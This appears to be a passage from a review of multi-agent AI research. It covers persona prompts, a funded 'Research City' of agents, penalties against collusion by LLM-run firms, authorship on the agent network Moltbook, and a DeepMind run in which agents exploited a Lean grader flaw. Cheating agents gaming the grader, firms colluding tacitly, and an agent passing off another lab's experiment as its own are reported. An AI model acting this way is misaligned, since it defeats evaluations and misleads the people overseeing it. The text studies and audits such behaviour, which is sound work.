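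Short records can produce positive values by chance, so the last step repeats the calculation on shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any stable roles, and rearranging blocks of rounds disrupts how behaviour develops over time. Only values clearly above those from shuffled data count as coordination.

### Personas and thinking about others

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended starting from the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the persona and told agents to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust to complement them.

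| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents predict the group's error | No | No | Yes |

Pairwise synergy was least common with the third prompt, so synergy alone is not a sign of useful teamwork. Riedl attributes much of the coupling in plain groups to oscillation. Agents with personas developed more stable differences, and the third prompt increased these differences further and tied them to the shared target.

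The specific personas in a group did not matter. Personas seem to work by giving identical agents a reason to differ, much as private random numbers helped Waggle's agents elect a leader. The third prompt goes further and describes the complementary behaviour the researcher hoped to find, so its result is better evidence of steering by the prompt than of spontaneous order.

The results also depend on how the data are analysed. On the first measure, only about 3.5% of single groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling all the groups. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two, pairwise synergy was significant for every prompt except the third under one correction, and for only the third under another. An auditor who applied the test to one working group could easily reach the wrong verdict.

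The prompts did not significantly change how often GPT-4.1 groups won. Qwen3 groups won 51% of the time with the plain prompt, 71% with personas and 58% with the instruction to think about others. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about one another, until Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

### How much a prompt can add

Most of the coordination in these experiments was at least partly prompted. Anthropic told the forum group to review findings and the game groups to work together, although the agents chose their own specialities and files. The truces are the clearest exception, since no one had told those agents that the others existed. Truces were common with Mythos 5 but not with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6.

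Even without an instruction to coordinate, the way information is presented to agents can affect whether they do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, let 17 agents move around a circle after reading where the others were. GPT agents lined up in all six runs at each of two settings when they read a short numerical summary, but in none when they read a histogram. At the stronger setting, Claude agents lined up with the histogram but not with the summary. A designer's choice of format may therefore affect how ordered a group becomes, and the effect may depend on the model.

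Giving agents titles in their prompts seems to add little. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that the chief executive in the game experiment had no special powers. The agent could not cancel work or control a budget, so the experiment tested the effect of a job title more than the effect of a hierarchy.

Groups do better when instructions name specific actions. On three hidden-profile tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 23.3% by default, 36.7% when Li and colleagues told them that members might know different things, and 46.7% when they told them to share everything. A single agent with all the facts scored 73.3%, so telling groups to share everything closed about half the gap. On a larger set of 18 tasks, a fixed procedure raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0%. Each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might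 be wrong, for two rounds, before the group voted.

The procedure worked even though the agents weren't told that their information differed. So for hidden-profile problems, a designer probably gains more by deciding when agents must speak, and about what, than by giving them roles or asking them to cooperate. Such a procedure still depends on agents following it, unless software enforces it.

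## A society of ten thousand research agents under designed institutions

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, propose governing large populations of agents through institutions instead of instructions, and have built such a society for AI research. Their premise is that these populations will become organised whether or not designers plan it, so designers should provide the organisation explicitly. Their main example is the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's test agents divided up work that nobody had approved. *The Station* (2025) describes another case, in which agents given no research objective in a shared environment developed their own culture, division of labour and metaphysical beliefs, and sometimes collective delusions.

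The premise is probably too strong. The roles in Dochkina's groups changed from task to task, and several of Anthropic's game-building groups abandoned much of their work. Agents can also add an unplanned organisation to a designed one. But the argument needs only a weaker premise, that large populations of agents sometimes organise themselves in ways their operators would not have chosen.

Asaria and colleagues think the usual arrangements fail at this scale. A pipeline takes one project through fixed stages but can't choose between projects. A planner, an agent that directs all the others, would have to identify in advance which questions will produce useful results. A swarm, which has a shared environment but no institutions, duplicates work. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates.

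Their alternative, Research City, runs on Primus, a research system from their company, Transformer Lab. They therefore have a commercial interest in the city's success. BetaKit's *Transformer Lab wants to automate research with new AI tool Primus* describes a team of four, and Hemmadi (2026) describes the company's competition with far better funded firms.

The city's count of ten thousand researchers includes every agent that has ever done research there, so fewer may be active at once. A few hundred are principal investigators, which keep a persistent identity and a memory of their own work. Each belongs to a lab and, once funded, directs a group of about a hundred agents. Inside a project, the group works as an ordinary pipeline, so the new institutions govern only the investigators.

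### One round of funding

The city's only scarce resource is credit, which pays for compute. A round begins when certain labs receive a call that sets out a subject, a budget and a time horizon. Every investigator in those labs then writes either a proposal, with a method and a budget, or a decline, which is a full document that argues against doing the work.

Suppose a call for proposals offers $10,000 for ways to make training cheaper. A maverick investigator, who tends to avoid what others have tried, proposes a new technique for $6,000. A follower proposes to extend a known technique for $3,000. A sceptic asks for $4,000 to replicate an earlier result. A fourth investigator declines to apply, arguing that any model trained on this budget would be too small to be informative.

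Three AI judge personas score each proposal separately. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether the potential payoff justifies the risk. If the sceptic's and the maverick's proposals rank highest, they use up the budget, but if the follower's and the maverick's rank highest, $1,000 returns to the pool.

Each funded group sends back a report that gives the source of every number. Sceptics can then apply for credit to replicate or refute the result, and they never exchange messages with the investigators they check. The investigators read one another's papers at periodic internal conferences and use them to inform their next proposals. The wait between conferences is meant to keep the labs from converging too early.

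The boldness judge scored proposals about 12 points out of 100 lower than the other two judges. An equal deduction from every proposal would not change a ranking based on average scores, so it matters more whether the three judges make independent mistakes. Asaria and colleagues compare a panel of similar personas to human reviewers from a single school, and regard three judges as a minimum.

Writing a proposal takes an agent very little effort, and one small call for proposals drew almost a hundred. Possible remedies are an application fee, a limit per lab, or a quick first screening. Investigators are free to decline, but Asaria and colleagues do not report how many did. The rate may depend on the model, as abstention did in Dochkina's experiment.

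### The mayor's four levers

One person governs each city as its mayor. The mayor writes the calls for proposals, chooses which labs receive them, sets the size of the credit pool, and can adjust the review, for instance by rewriting the judges' personas or grading proposals alongside them. The mayor does not assign work, because each call goes to a set of labs, any investigator can refuse it, and the proposals compete. The reasoning is that knowledge about promising questions is scattered among the researchers, so the mayor should decide what to fund and leave the rest to them.

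This distinction would weaken if the mayor sent a narrow call to a single lab, because the lab's investigators could decide little except whether to accept. The mayor's calls did become narrower as the labs published papers. A mayor who can also rewrite the judges can favour a line of work without assigning it to anyone.

In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026), a co-author of the naming-game study, argues against giving one sovereign all authority over agents and prefers several institutions with different powers. Baronchelli also asks whether somebody harmed by an outcome can reach a person with the authority to correct it. In Research City, that person could only be the mayor. Asaria and colleagues warn that letting applicants answer their reviews would open a channel for collusion between applicants and judges.

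The calls, invitations and review instructions are all text, so agents could rewrite them if the mayor asked the society to improve its own institutions. Agents could not enlarge the compute pool, so Asaria and colleagues call it the natural point of human control, although it works only if the agents have no other source of compute.

### The disputed 30% saving

The mayor gave the city one broad direction, to improve the pretraining of language models, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. The labs read the literature and chose to study growth, an approach that builds a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. An early lab found a small gain, but its paper left open whether to count the small model's training as part of the large model's training. Another lab found that whether growth was better than starting from scratch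 depended on this choice.

A later call for proposals went to every lab. One lab that had taken no part in the early work proposed to rebuild the whole training process and count the compute used to train the small model as part of the grown model's total. With equal total compute, the grown model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17% lower than that of the same model trained from scratch. The lab compared this with how from-scratch models improve as compute increases, and concluded that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less compute.

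The lab trained each version three times, and the gap between the methods was almost a hundred times larger than the differences among the from-scratch runs. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in a single run, but repeated runs can't reveal an error in the process they share. The lab had also reassembled the training data, and its from-scratch model performed quite differently from the earlier lab's. Several other labs tested the claim without exchanging messages, and they did not all reach the same answer. The mayor has opened a new call to settle the matter, and no outside reviewer has yet assessed the papers.

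The labs filed about 150 proposals and won a few tens of grants. No person had to act between the opening of a call and the first reports. This shows that the funding cycle can run by itself, but not that it chooses research well. Nobody has compared Research City with a planner or an unorganised swarm at equal compute, as Asaria and colleagues acknowledge.

They suggest a planner would have had to decide in advance that accounting was the problem, but the early labs had already raised the accounting question in their papers, which a planner could also have read. The closest evidence they cite is a study of 16 agents, in which a network with investigators, review panels and reputation produced better findings than independent agents with the same budget. They plan to give a planner and a swarm the same calls and credit as the city, and to compare paper quality, the variety of funded work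 and results per dollar.

The labs reported failures too. One found that widening a model late in training made it unusable, and another found that two remedies for a demographic bias did not work. In a separate test, Asaria and colleagues asked a group of agents to prove tighter bounds on a number in combinatorics, using proofs that could be checked by hand. Only computer searches had narrowed the bounds before. The group reported that it had found no such proofs.

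Asaria and colleagues advise giving agents a purpose, such as advancing their field, instead of a goal, so that a negative result counts as an outcome. They did not test agents with a goal for comparison, so their results can't show that this made the difference. A lab loses no credit for a negative result, but its reputation could still suffer, because the designers have not decided whether such a result counts as a success. If the judges can see reputations, early winners may keep winning regardless of merit. In that case, the designers would use a lottery to choose among proposals near the funding line.

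### Fines against a rule in the prompt

The case for institutions rather than instructions rests partly on an experiment in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which Asaria and colleagues cite accurately. A system of enforced penalties cut severe collusion from 50% to 5.6% of simulated market runs, while a prompt forbidding collusion gave no reliable improvement.

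Each market had two firms run by language models, and the firms repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. In the earlier study that the experiment builds on, the price of each good was

P = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the total amount produced. Each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If each firm responds as well as it can to the other's output, it makes 46.7 units of its cheaper good and 26.7 of the other. The price is 63.33, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If the firms instead divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper good only. The price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. The firms had no way to talk, but they could see each other's output and arrive at this division tacitly.

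Penalties deter a firm when

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its size and Δπ is the gain from colluding, here about 356 per round. The first fine was 35% of the round's profit, which would be 630, so it deters if the chance of paying it is at least 56%. The highest fine took the whole profit and would deter at about 20%.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets in each of three conditions, using six combinations of models.

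| Collusion rating | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The enforcement software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 markets. The existence of penalties was therefore not enough to prevent misconduct in most markets.

The anti-collusion prompt's effect varied between models. On a scale from 0 to 4, it lowered Grok-4 Fast's average from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. Only one such prompt was tested this way, and wording may matter. Baronchelli cites another market study, in which small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far language-model sellers raised their prices.

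The measure of collusion has a more serious problem. It depends on how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each market is, and the software penalised firms partly for the same two things. A firm could therefore improve its rating and avoid fines by making more of the good it is worse at producing, whatever happened to prices. In the earlier study, firms often made about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. The formula gives a price of 57.50 for that split, which is below the competitive price, yet it would count as severe collusion on the scale. The experiment is therefore good evidence that enforced penalties change agents' behaviour, but weaker evidence that they protect buyers.

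Firms under enforcement also received regular notices about their status and how to improve it, while the other prompt stayed the same. No condition had the notices without the fines, so some of the improvement may have come from the notices.

Research City mixes the two approaches. Its credit limits resemble the fines, since an agent can't spend credit it doesn't have. The investigators' dispositions and the judges' standards are set in text, and this experiment gives little reason to expect agents to follow text alone when incentives push the other way.

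### Institutions that suit one model and not another

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) found that an enforced rule can also do harm. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, they turned seven historical governments into arrangements of agents. In the version based on Tang China, one agent plans, a reviewer can send the plan back, and six ministries carry it out. In the version based on Edo Japan, a coordinator divides the task between four domains that work in parallel. The Mongol version passes the work along a chain. The table gives average scores on PinchBench, a set of 23 short tasks that require tools.

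| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1% | 21.7% | 63.8% |
| Mongol | 59.3% | 67.3% | 46.3% |
| Tang | 88.2% | 21.6% | 27.2% |
| Edo | 83.7% | 12.3% | 87.7% |

Each model did best under a different government. With Kimi, the Tang reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before it approved one. On a harder set of 104 tasks, the gap between the best and worst governments shrank from about 57–61 percentage points to 8–12.

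Fei and colleagues ran each combination once, and each government came with its own prompts, so structure may not explain all of the differences. None of the seven governments makes agents compete for a budget. Research City's panel ranks proposals instead of sending them back, which avoids endless revision. But the Tang result suggests that a mayor who changes the underlying model should test the judges again, because the new model may fail to meet standards that the old one could.

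### The case for banning large swarms

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that large swarms of agents should be illegal, which would rule out a society of this size. His reasons are that agents need a person in the loop to behave well, and that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, similarly argues that starting more coding agents does not give the person in charge more attention, and that every judgement about the agents' work still has to pass through that person.

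Research City offers a partial answer, because its mayor reads proposals and reports instead of following ten thousand agents. This works only if the reports are honest. In one project, an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, treated another lab's experiment as its own earlier work and cited the results. Davenport could fairly argue that this happens when nobody monitors the agents.

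However, the limit of ten is Davenport's estimate, and small groups also cause trouble, as Anthropic's three agents with incompatible tasks did. A numerical limit would also be easy to evade, since a company could run a hundred teams of nine with access to the same files.

A ban would also have drawbacks. Davenport mentions that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which shows what large swarms can achieve. But OpenAI could not rule out that the agents had seen data from a researcher who was close to a solution. This supports Davenport's worry about oversight, because even OpenAI could not fully establish how the agents had solved the problem. A limit based on how much of a swarm's activity its operator can account for would address that worry more directly than a limit on the number of agents.

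Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, put more weight on the environment that agents share. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch, so fewer captains may heed the next warning. Similarly, well-behaved agents may lose out to less scrupulous ones, and training each model well does not guarantee a well-behaved population. Bariach and Law expect agents to meet where no authority oversees them. In that case, p in the deterrence formula is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter misconduct.

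This is an argument for institutions, but they are easy to build in Research City because one owner runs every agent and can cut off its credit. Agents from rival companies have no common authority over them. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms.

### What the city's records let an auditor check

Research City keeps a dated record of each investigator's proposals, declines, projects and results. An auditor can read a proposal to see what a lab expected before it had any data. One lab put a numerical prediction in its proposal and later reported that the measurement did not match it. If the lab had left the prediction out of its paper, an auditor could still have found it in the proposal.

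Declines record objections that most funding systems never collect. When a project fails, an auditor can see whether anyone predicted the failure and whether the mayor went ahead anyway. Judging the panel is harder because rejected proposals produce no results to compare with its scores. The proposed lottery would help because it would choose at random among proposals of similar rank, so some lower-scoring ones would get funded.

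The provenance of a number shows which experiment it came from. When the agent adopted another lab's experiment, the experiment and its results were real, so an auditor would also have needed to know who had started it. If every computing job carried the number of the grant that paid for it, an auditor could spot borrowed experiments and any that a lab ran but left out of its paper. Asaria and colleagues concede that their controls do not yet extend to the shared computers.

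They also do not describe any protection against later changes to the records. The market experiment had stronger safeguards. Its log only allowed additions and linked each penalty to the evidence and the rule behind it, and a cryptographic hash identified the exact version of the rules. Because the software detected violations with fixed thresholds, an auditor could repeat its decisions exactly, whereas a language-model judge may give the same proposal a different score the second time.

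The society's institutions receive only each project's proposal and final report. An auditor would also need the transcripts to find out why a group dropped an experiment or which of its hundred agents made a mistake.

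## Moltbook and the problem of telling agents from people

An auditor of Research City can read each investigator's proposals and knows which agent wrote them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, outsiders can read the posts but not the prompts or reasoning behind them, so they usually can't tell whether a post was the agent's idea or its owner's. This matters because Moltbook became famous for what its agents seemed to do unprompted. Within days they appeared to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and planned a secret language.

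### Who was on Moltbook

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topical forums called submolts, while the rules allow people only to watch. Most agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to its owner's computer and accounts. To add an agent to Moltbook, its owner sets it up, gives it the site's instructions and claims it through an account on X.

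OpenClaw keeps an agent's character, memory and schedule in text files, as Lewis (2026) explains in *Autoreflection*. At each scheduled wake-up, or heartbeat, the program loads these files into the model, which reads recent posts and decides whether to write something. The owner can also tell the agent to post at any time. Both the owner and an agent with the right permissions can edit the files.

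On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone. It showed that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 each. It also exposed the keys that let a program post under an agent's name, so a person could post as any agent.

Most registered agents never posted, and researchers collected different parts of what the others wrote. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mapped the early discussions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents influenced one another. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders can attribute posts at all. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026),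 Lai, Woemmel and colleagues followed the site for longer and questioned owners.

| Study | Data up to | Posts | Comments | Active accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 4 February | 122,000 | 517,000 | 22,000 |
| Li, Li and Zhou | 8 February | 290,000 | 1.8 million | 39,000 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 8 February | 371,000 | 3.9 million | 47,000 |
| Ning Li | 10 February | 227,000 | 447,000 | 56,000 |
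| Lai and colleagues | 15 June | 3.0 million | 10.4 million | 182,000 |

These counts are hard to reconcile. Ning Li describes the collection of posts as exhaustive, yet Zerhoudi and colleagues found many more posts over a shorter period and estimated that they had collected only about half of the total. Outsiders therefore lack even a complete list of what the agents posted.

### What the agents discussed

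Li, Ma and colleagues used a program to sort 106,136 English post titles into 150 clusters, which they grouped by hand into six themes. Consciousness and identity made up 31% of posts, code and infrastructure 22%, cryptocurrency and trading 18%, greetings and community rituals 16%, security 8%, and help for people 5%.

The large share for consciousness is less surprising given what the agents had read. One wrote that it woke each morning without memories and checked its diary to find out who it was, which is roughly how OpenClaw works. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) traces much of the discussion to the identity files and instructions that the model reads before it writes. Moltbook's instructions also suggested starting a discussion about life as an agent.

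The agents mostly commented on posts and rarely replied to each other's comments. They made four replies to comments for every hundred comments on posts, and 12.9% of the links between agents were mutual. Ning Li reports a much lower figure, 1.09%, and contrasts it with 20–30% in human networks. But that analysis used only 11.6% of the comments and left out replies to comments. Missing data lowers this measure, because if half the links are removed at random, each remaining link is half as likely to be mutual. The real figure is probably closer to that of Li, Ma and colleagues.

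### Whether agents influenced one another

Li, Li and Zhou converted the posts into vectors to compare their meanings, as SelfOrg does with answers. The average post stabilised within days, but individual posts stayed as varied as before.

To test whether agents followed votes, they divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of ten. In each block they averaged the best-rated 30% and the worst-rated 30%, and then measured

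NP = [d(next, worst) − d(current, worst)] − [d(next, best) − d(current, best)],

where d is the distance between averages, and "current" and "next" are the averages of a block and the one after it. NP is positive if an agent moves towards what others liked and away from what they didn't. The results centred on zero and looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes. Agents also moved no closer to a post after commenting on it than to a random post from the same day.

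No stable leaders emerged either, since the most influential accounts changed from day to day. When Li, Li and Zhou posted 45 requests for agents to recommend notable users or posts, only 15 got any comments and only one got valid recommendations. The lack of replies is weak evidence, though, because most agents may never have seen the requests.

The other tests are more convincing but still narrow. The voting test included only agents with at least 20 posts in twelve days, which leaves out most accounts. An agent could also pick up a trick or a phrase without changing its usual subjects. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work that did find agents shifting towards content that earned votes.

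Over a longer period, Lai and colleagues found that agents' posts became somewhat more repetitive. On a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated Reddit posts about 0.89, an agent's posts in one week were about 0.49 apart on average. This distance shrank by 0.013 a week over an agent's first four weeks, or about a tenth in total. The distance between an agent's posts and those of other agents started at about 0.32 and shrank by only 0.0024 a week, and just 45% of agents showed any decline in it. There is therefore little sign that a shared culture was making agents more alike.

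### The timing test

Ning Li's main method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, while an owner who steps in should make the intervals irregular. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

CoV = s / m,

where m is the average time between an account's posts and s is the standard deviation. Li counts a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify.

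An agent can fail this test even when no human is involved. If it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its CoV is √(1 − p), so it has to post more than 75% of the time to count as autonomous. If it posts half the time, its CoV is 0.71.

The site also went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach. An agent with twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a CoV of 1.44, which would classify it as human-influenced. Li describes removing only intervals shorter than a second, so the outage probably caused many regular agents to be misclassified. In the week after the restart, when the outage no longer affected the intervals, between 39% and 48% of accounts counted as autonomous.

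Li treats the outage as the main validation of the method. All owners had to log their agents in again, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first, but elsewhere in the paper attributes a rise in autonomous accounts to scheduled agents returning first. Li's restart date of 3 February is also doubtful, because 44 hours after the shutdown was 2 February, and Li, Li and Zhou recorded 19,753 agents interacting that day. The six hours that Li examined may therefore have begun a day late. In any case, a quick return shows that an owner was paying attention, not that the owner wrote the posts.

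The other signals, promotional language and the owners' profiles, had almost no association with timing. Li interprets this as evidence that the signals measure different kinds of human influence, but it also means that nothing else confirms the classification.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) looked instead for signs of human sleep and weekends, and flagged only 8.8% of its sample as possibly human-controlled. Its test defines night by US Eastern Time, which is a weakness because many owners live elsewhere. Lewis argues that timing can prove automation, since some accounts posted in ways no person could, but that irregular timing does not prove a person was involved. This seems right, so the 54.8% figure is not a usable estimate of human control.

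### The religion and the plots

Ning Li also searched for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention and checked how common each theme was before and after the outage.

| Theme | First poster's timing | Fall after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
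| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Manifestos against humanity | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

The three verdicts based on timing have the same weaknesses as the timing test. The verdict on the manifestos depends on their steep decline, but "my human" also declined steeply, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instructions. The first post containing a keyword also may not have inspired the later ones. For example, the earliest "consciousness" post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

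Evidence about particular posts is stronger. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several viral screenshots could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people used the site's security flaws to stage a famous post about a secret language.

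So at least some of the most striking material came from people. Nobody has shown that an agent started the manifestos without a person's suggestion, and nobody has shown whether Crustafarianism began with an agent or a person. Before the outage, Crustafarianism appeared in only about 0.5% of content and hostility to humanity in about 0.4%, so these themes are little evidence of what the population as a whole was like.

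Timing was much better at revealing coordination. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents would be unlikely to do that by chance, so a single operator probably ran all four. The case also shows how automation differs from autonomy, since these accounts were highly automated but almost certainly served a person's plan.

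### What public posts can establish

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that better detectors can't determine whether an agent wrote a single post by itself or on its owner's instructions. For any post an agent might write by itself, a private instruction from its owner could have produced the same text at the same time, leaving the same public evidence. A post that responds to news faster than a person could have read it and given instructions is a partial exception, but a slower response could have come about either way.

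Public posts are more useful for measuring spread. Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked mentions of 47 capabilities, from programming tools to ways of attacking other agents, and found that they doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours. In the logistic equation, that is a b of about 0.06 per hour. They also report a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for diseases,

R₀ = 1/(1 − f),

where f is the share of capability-discussing agents that mentioned a given kind. For tools with both harmless and harmful uses, f was 71.7% and R₀ was 3.53. But this formula gives a value above 1 for anything that even one agent mentions, as the researchers acknowledge, so it is not evidence of contagion.

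A better test compared the times of the mentions with randomly shuffled times. Mentions of harmless and dual-use capabilities clustered more than chance would explain, while mentions of risky ones did not. The clusters could still have come from owners who read the same news and gave their agents similar instructions.

Writing style can help link posts from the same account. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a program identified which account had written a text 89.6% of the time on Moltbook, compared with 45.8% on Reddit. Such a program might help an auditor notice that an account has changed hands, but a consistent style could come from the model, the owner's instructions or both.

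### What would settle authorship

Crustafarianism began with a post announcing that the Church of Molt was open and had 63 prophet seats left. The same public post could have come about in any of five ways. The agent may have generated the idea on a scheduled run. Its owner may have given it a prophet's personality, asked it for a joke about a lobster religion, or dictated the text. Someone else may have posted it with a stolen key.

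Tracing the origin of a Moltbook post would require several private records. Moltbook's server logs could show which program and network address sent the post, which would help to expose a stolen key. The agent's own log could show whether a timer, another agent's mention or a message from the owner started the run. Dated copies of the agent's files, with the author of each edit recorded, would show whether the post's idea was already in its instructions. The full text the model read would show whether it had copied the idea from another post.

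Zerhoudi and colleagues say that disclosing the agents' system prompts would settle part of the question. It would not reveal instructions an owner gave later in a chat. An operator with full transcripts of its own agents has most of these records in one place, but on Moltbook they are scattered across thousands of owners' computers.

Asking the owners is a partial substitute. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Of those surveyed, 50 had changed their agent's set-up during the period in question, about two-thirds of them at least weekly. One owner broadened his agent's subject from food prices to finance because it kept responding to the same things. The timing test would miss this influence, because an agent can keep to its schedule while its owner changes what it writes about. The sample is small and favours agents with unusual output, but it suggests that agents and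 their owners share authorship of many posts. Lee and colleagues would call a population of closely directed agents a society of the agents' operators.

### Moltbook after February

Meta agreed in March to buy Moltbook. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Moltbook's team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

Ning Li wrote in February that the site had largely wound down, but agents were still posting in June. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. But *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that tens of thousands of accounts lasted less than two weeks and only hundreds lasted three months or more. Many owners have probably stopped running the agents from the first weeks, and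 may have deleted the files that would show who wrote the most famous posts.

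## How cheating spread among research and coding agents

On Moltbook, outsiders could not tell whether agents copied one another or followed their owners. Google DeepMind's researchers could see more when cheating spread among 100 of their own agents, because they ran all of them and could read their messages and notes. They described the case in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026. Later experiments have tested whether seeing a cheat causes other agents to cheat.

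### Thirty-four problems in 27 minutes

The agents ran on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The statements ranged from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures, as Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472*. The agents had a public bulletin board and direct messages. Whenever a submission passed the automatic grader, the platform copied it into a library that every agent could read. The system prompt forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and earn no credit.

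The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the grader. Other agents worked out the method from accepted files in the library, and 27 minutes later the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved. That was about twice the earlier rate, even though the agents had presumably solved the easier problems first. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the behaviour appeared again in independent runs.

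The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned peers or complained to the organisers |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working on honest proofs and never noticed |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the flaw, 24 objected and 14 cheated. Although the cheats were a minority, they took every remaining problem. The groups overlap slightly, since Clark mentions two converts that also sent the organisers technical reports about the flaw.

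The rules of the contest help explain why some honest agents began to cheat. Each problem locked once an agent had an accepted solution, so an honest agent could work on a proof and then lose the problem to an agent that submitted a fake. Some agents gave up on honest work after this happened repeatedly. Others saw fakes enter the library without consequence, and one decided that the warning in its prompt "now appears to be a bluff".

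In terms of the deterrence formula from the market experiment, these agents had concluded that the chance of a penalty was close to zero. The penalty was also small, because an agent caught cheating would get no credit for the problem, the same as if it had failed to solve it.

### Complaints that nobody read

An agent called prover-beta examined the library, realised that some of the proofs were fake and told three peers. It also filed bug reports demanding disqualifications and wrote in its journal that it would stop proving until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho ran its own test to confirm the flaw, declined to exploit it, posted a public warning and left the run. Other agents proposed fixes to the grader.

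The bug reports went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run. The agents could not dispute an accepted proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author.

Another whistleblower, prover-phi, asked the organisers to take credit away from the agents that cheated and reopen the problems. It also guessed that the problems had been planted to see whether agents would cheat. The Next Web says this guess was correct, but also reports that the researchers had only set out to study collaboration. If other agents also suspected a test, the 24% figure may overstate how many would object during ordinary work.

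### Contagion or similar agents

Two agents can behave alike because one influenced the other, because similar agents end up together, or because both face the same circumstances. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate this in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* with two friends who jump off a bridge. One may have inspired the other, they may have become friends because both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if hidden traits affect both people's ties and their behaviour, observational data can't separate influence from similarity without strong extra assumptions.

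Cheating can easily look contagious even when agents don't influence each other. Suppose half the agents in a population cheat 60% of the time, the other half cheat 10% of the time, and each agent works with a partner of its own type. Agents whose partner cheats will then cheat 53% of the time, while agents whose partner doesn't cheat will do so only 25% of the time.

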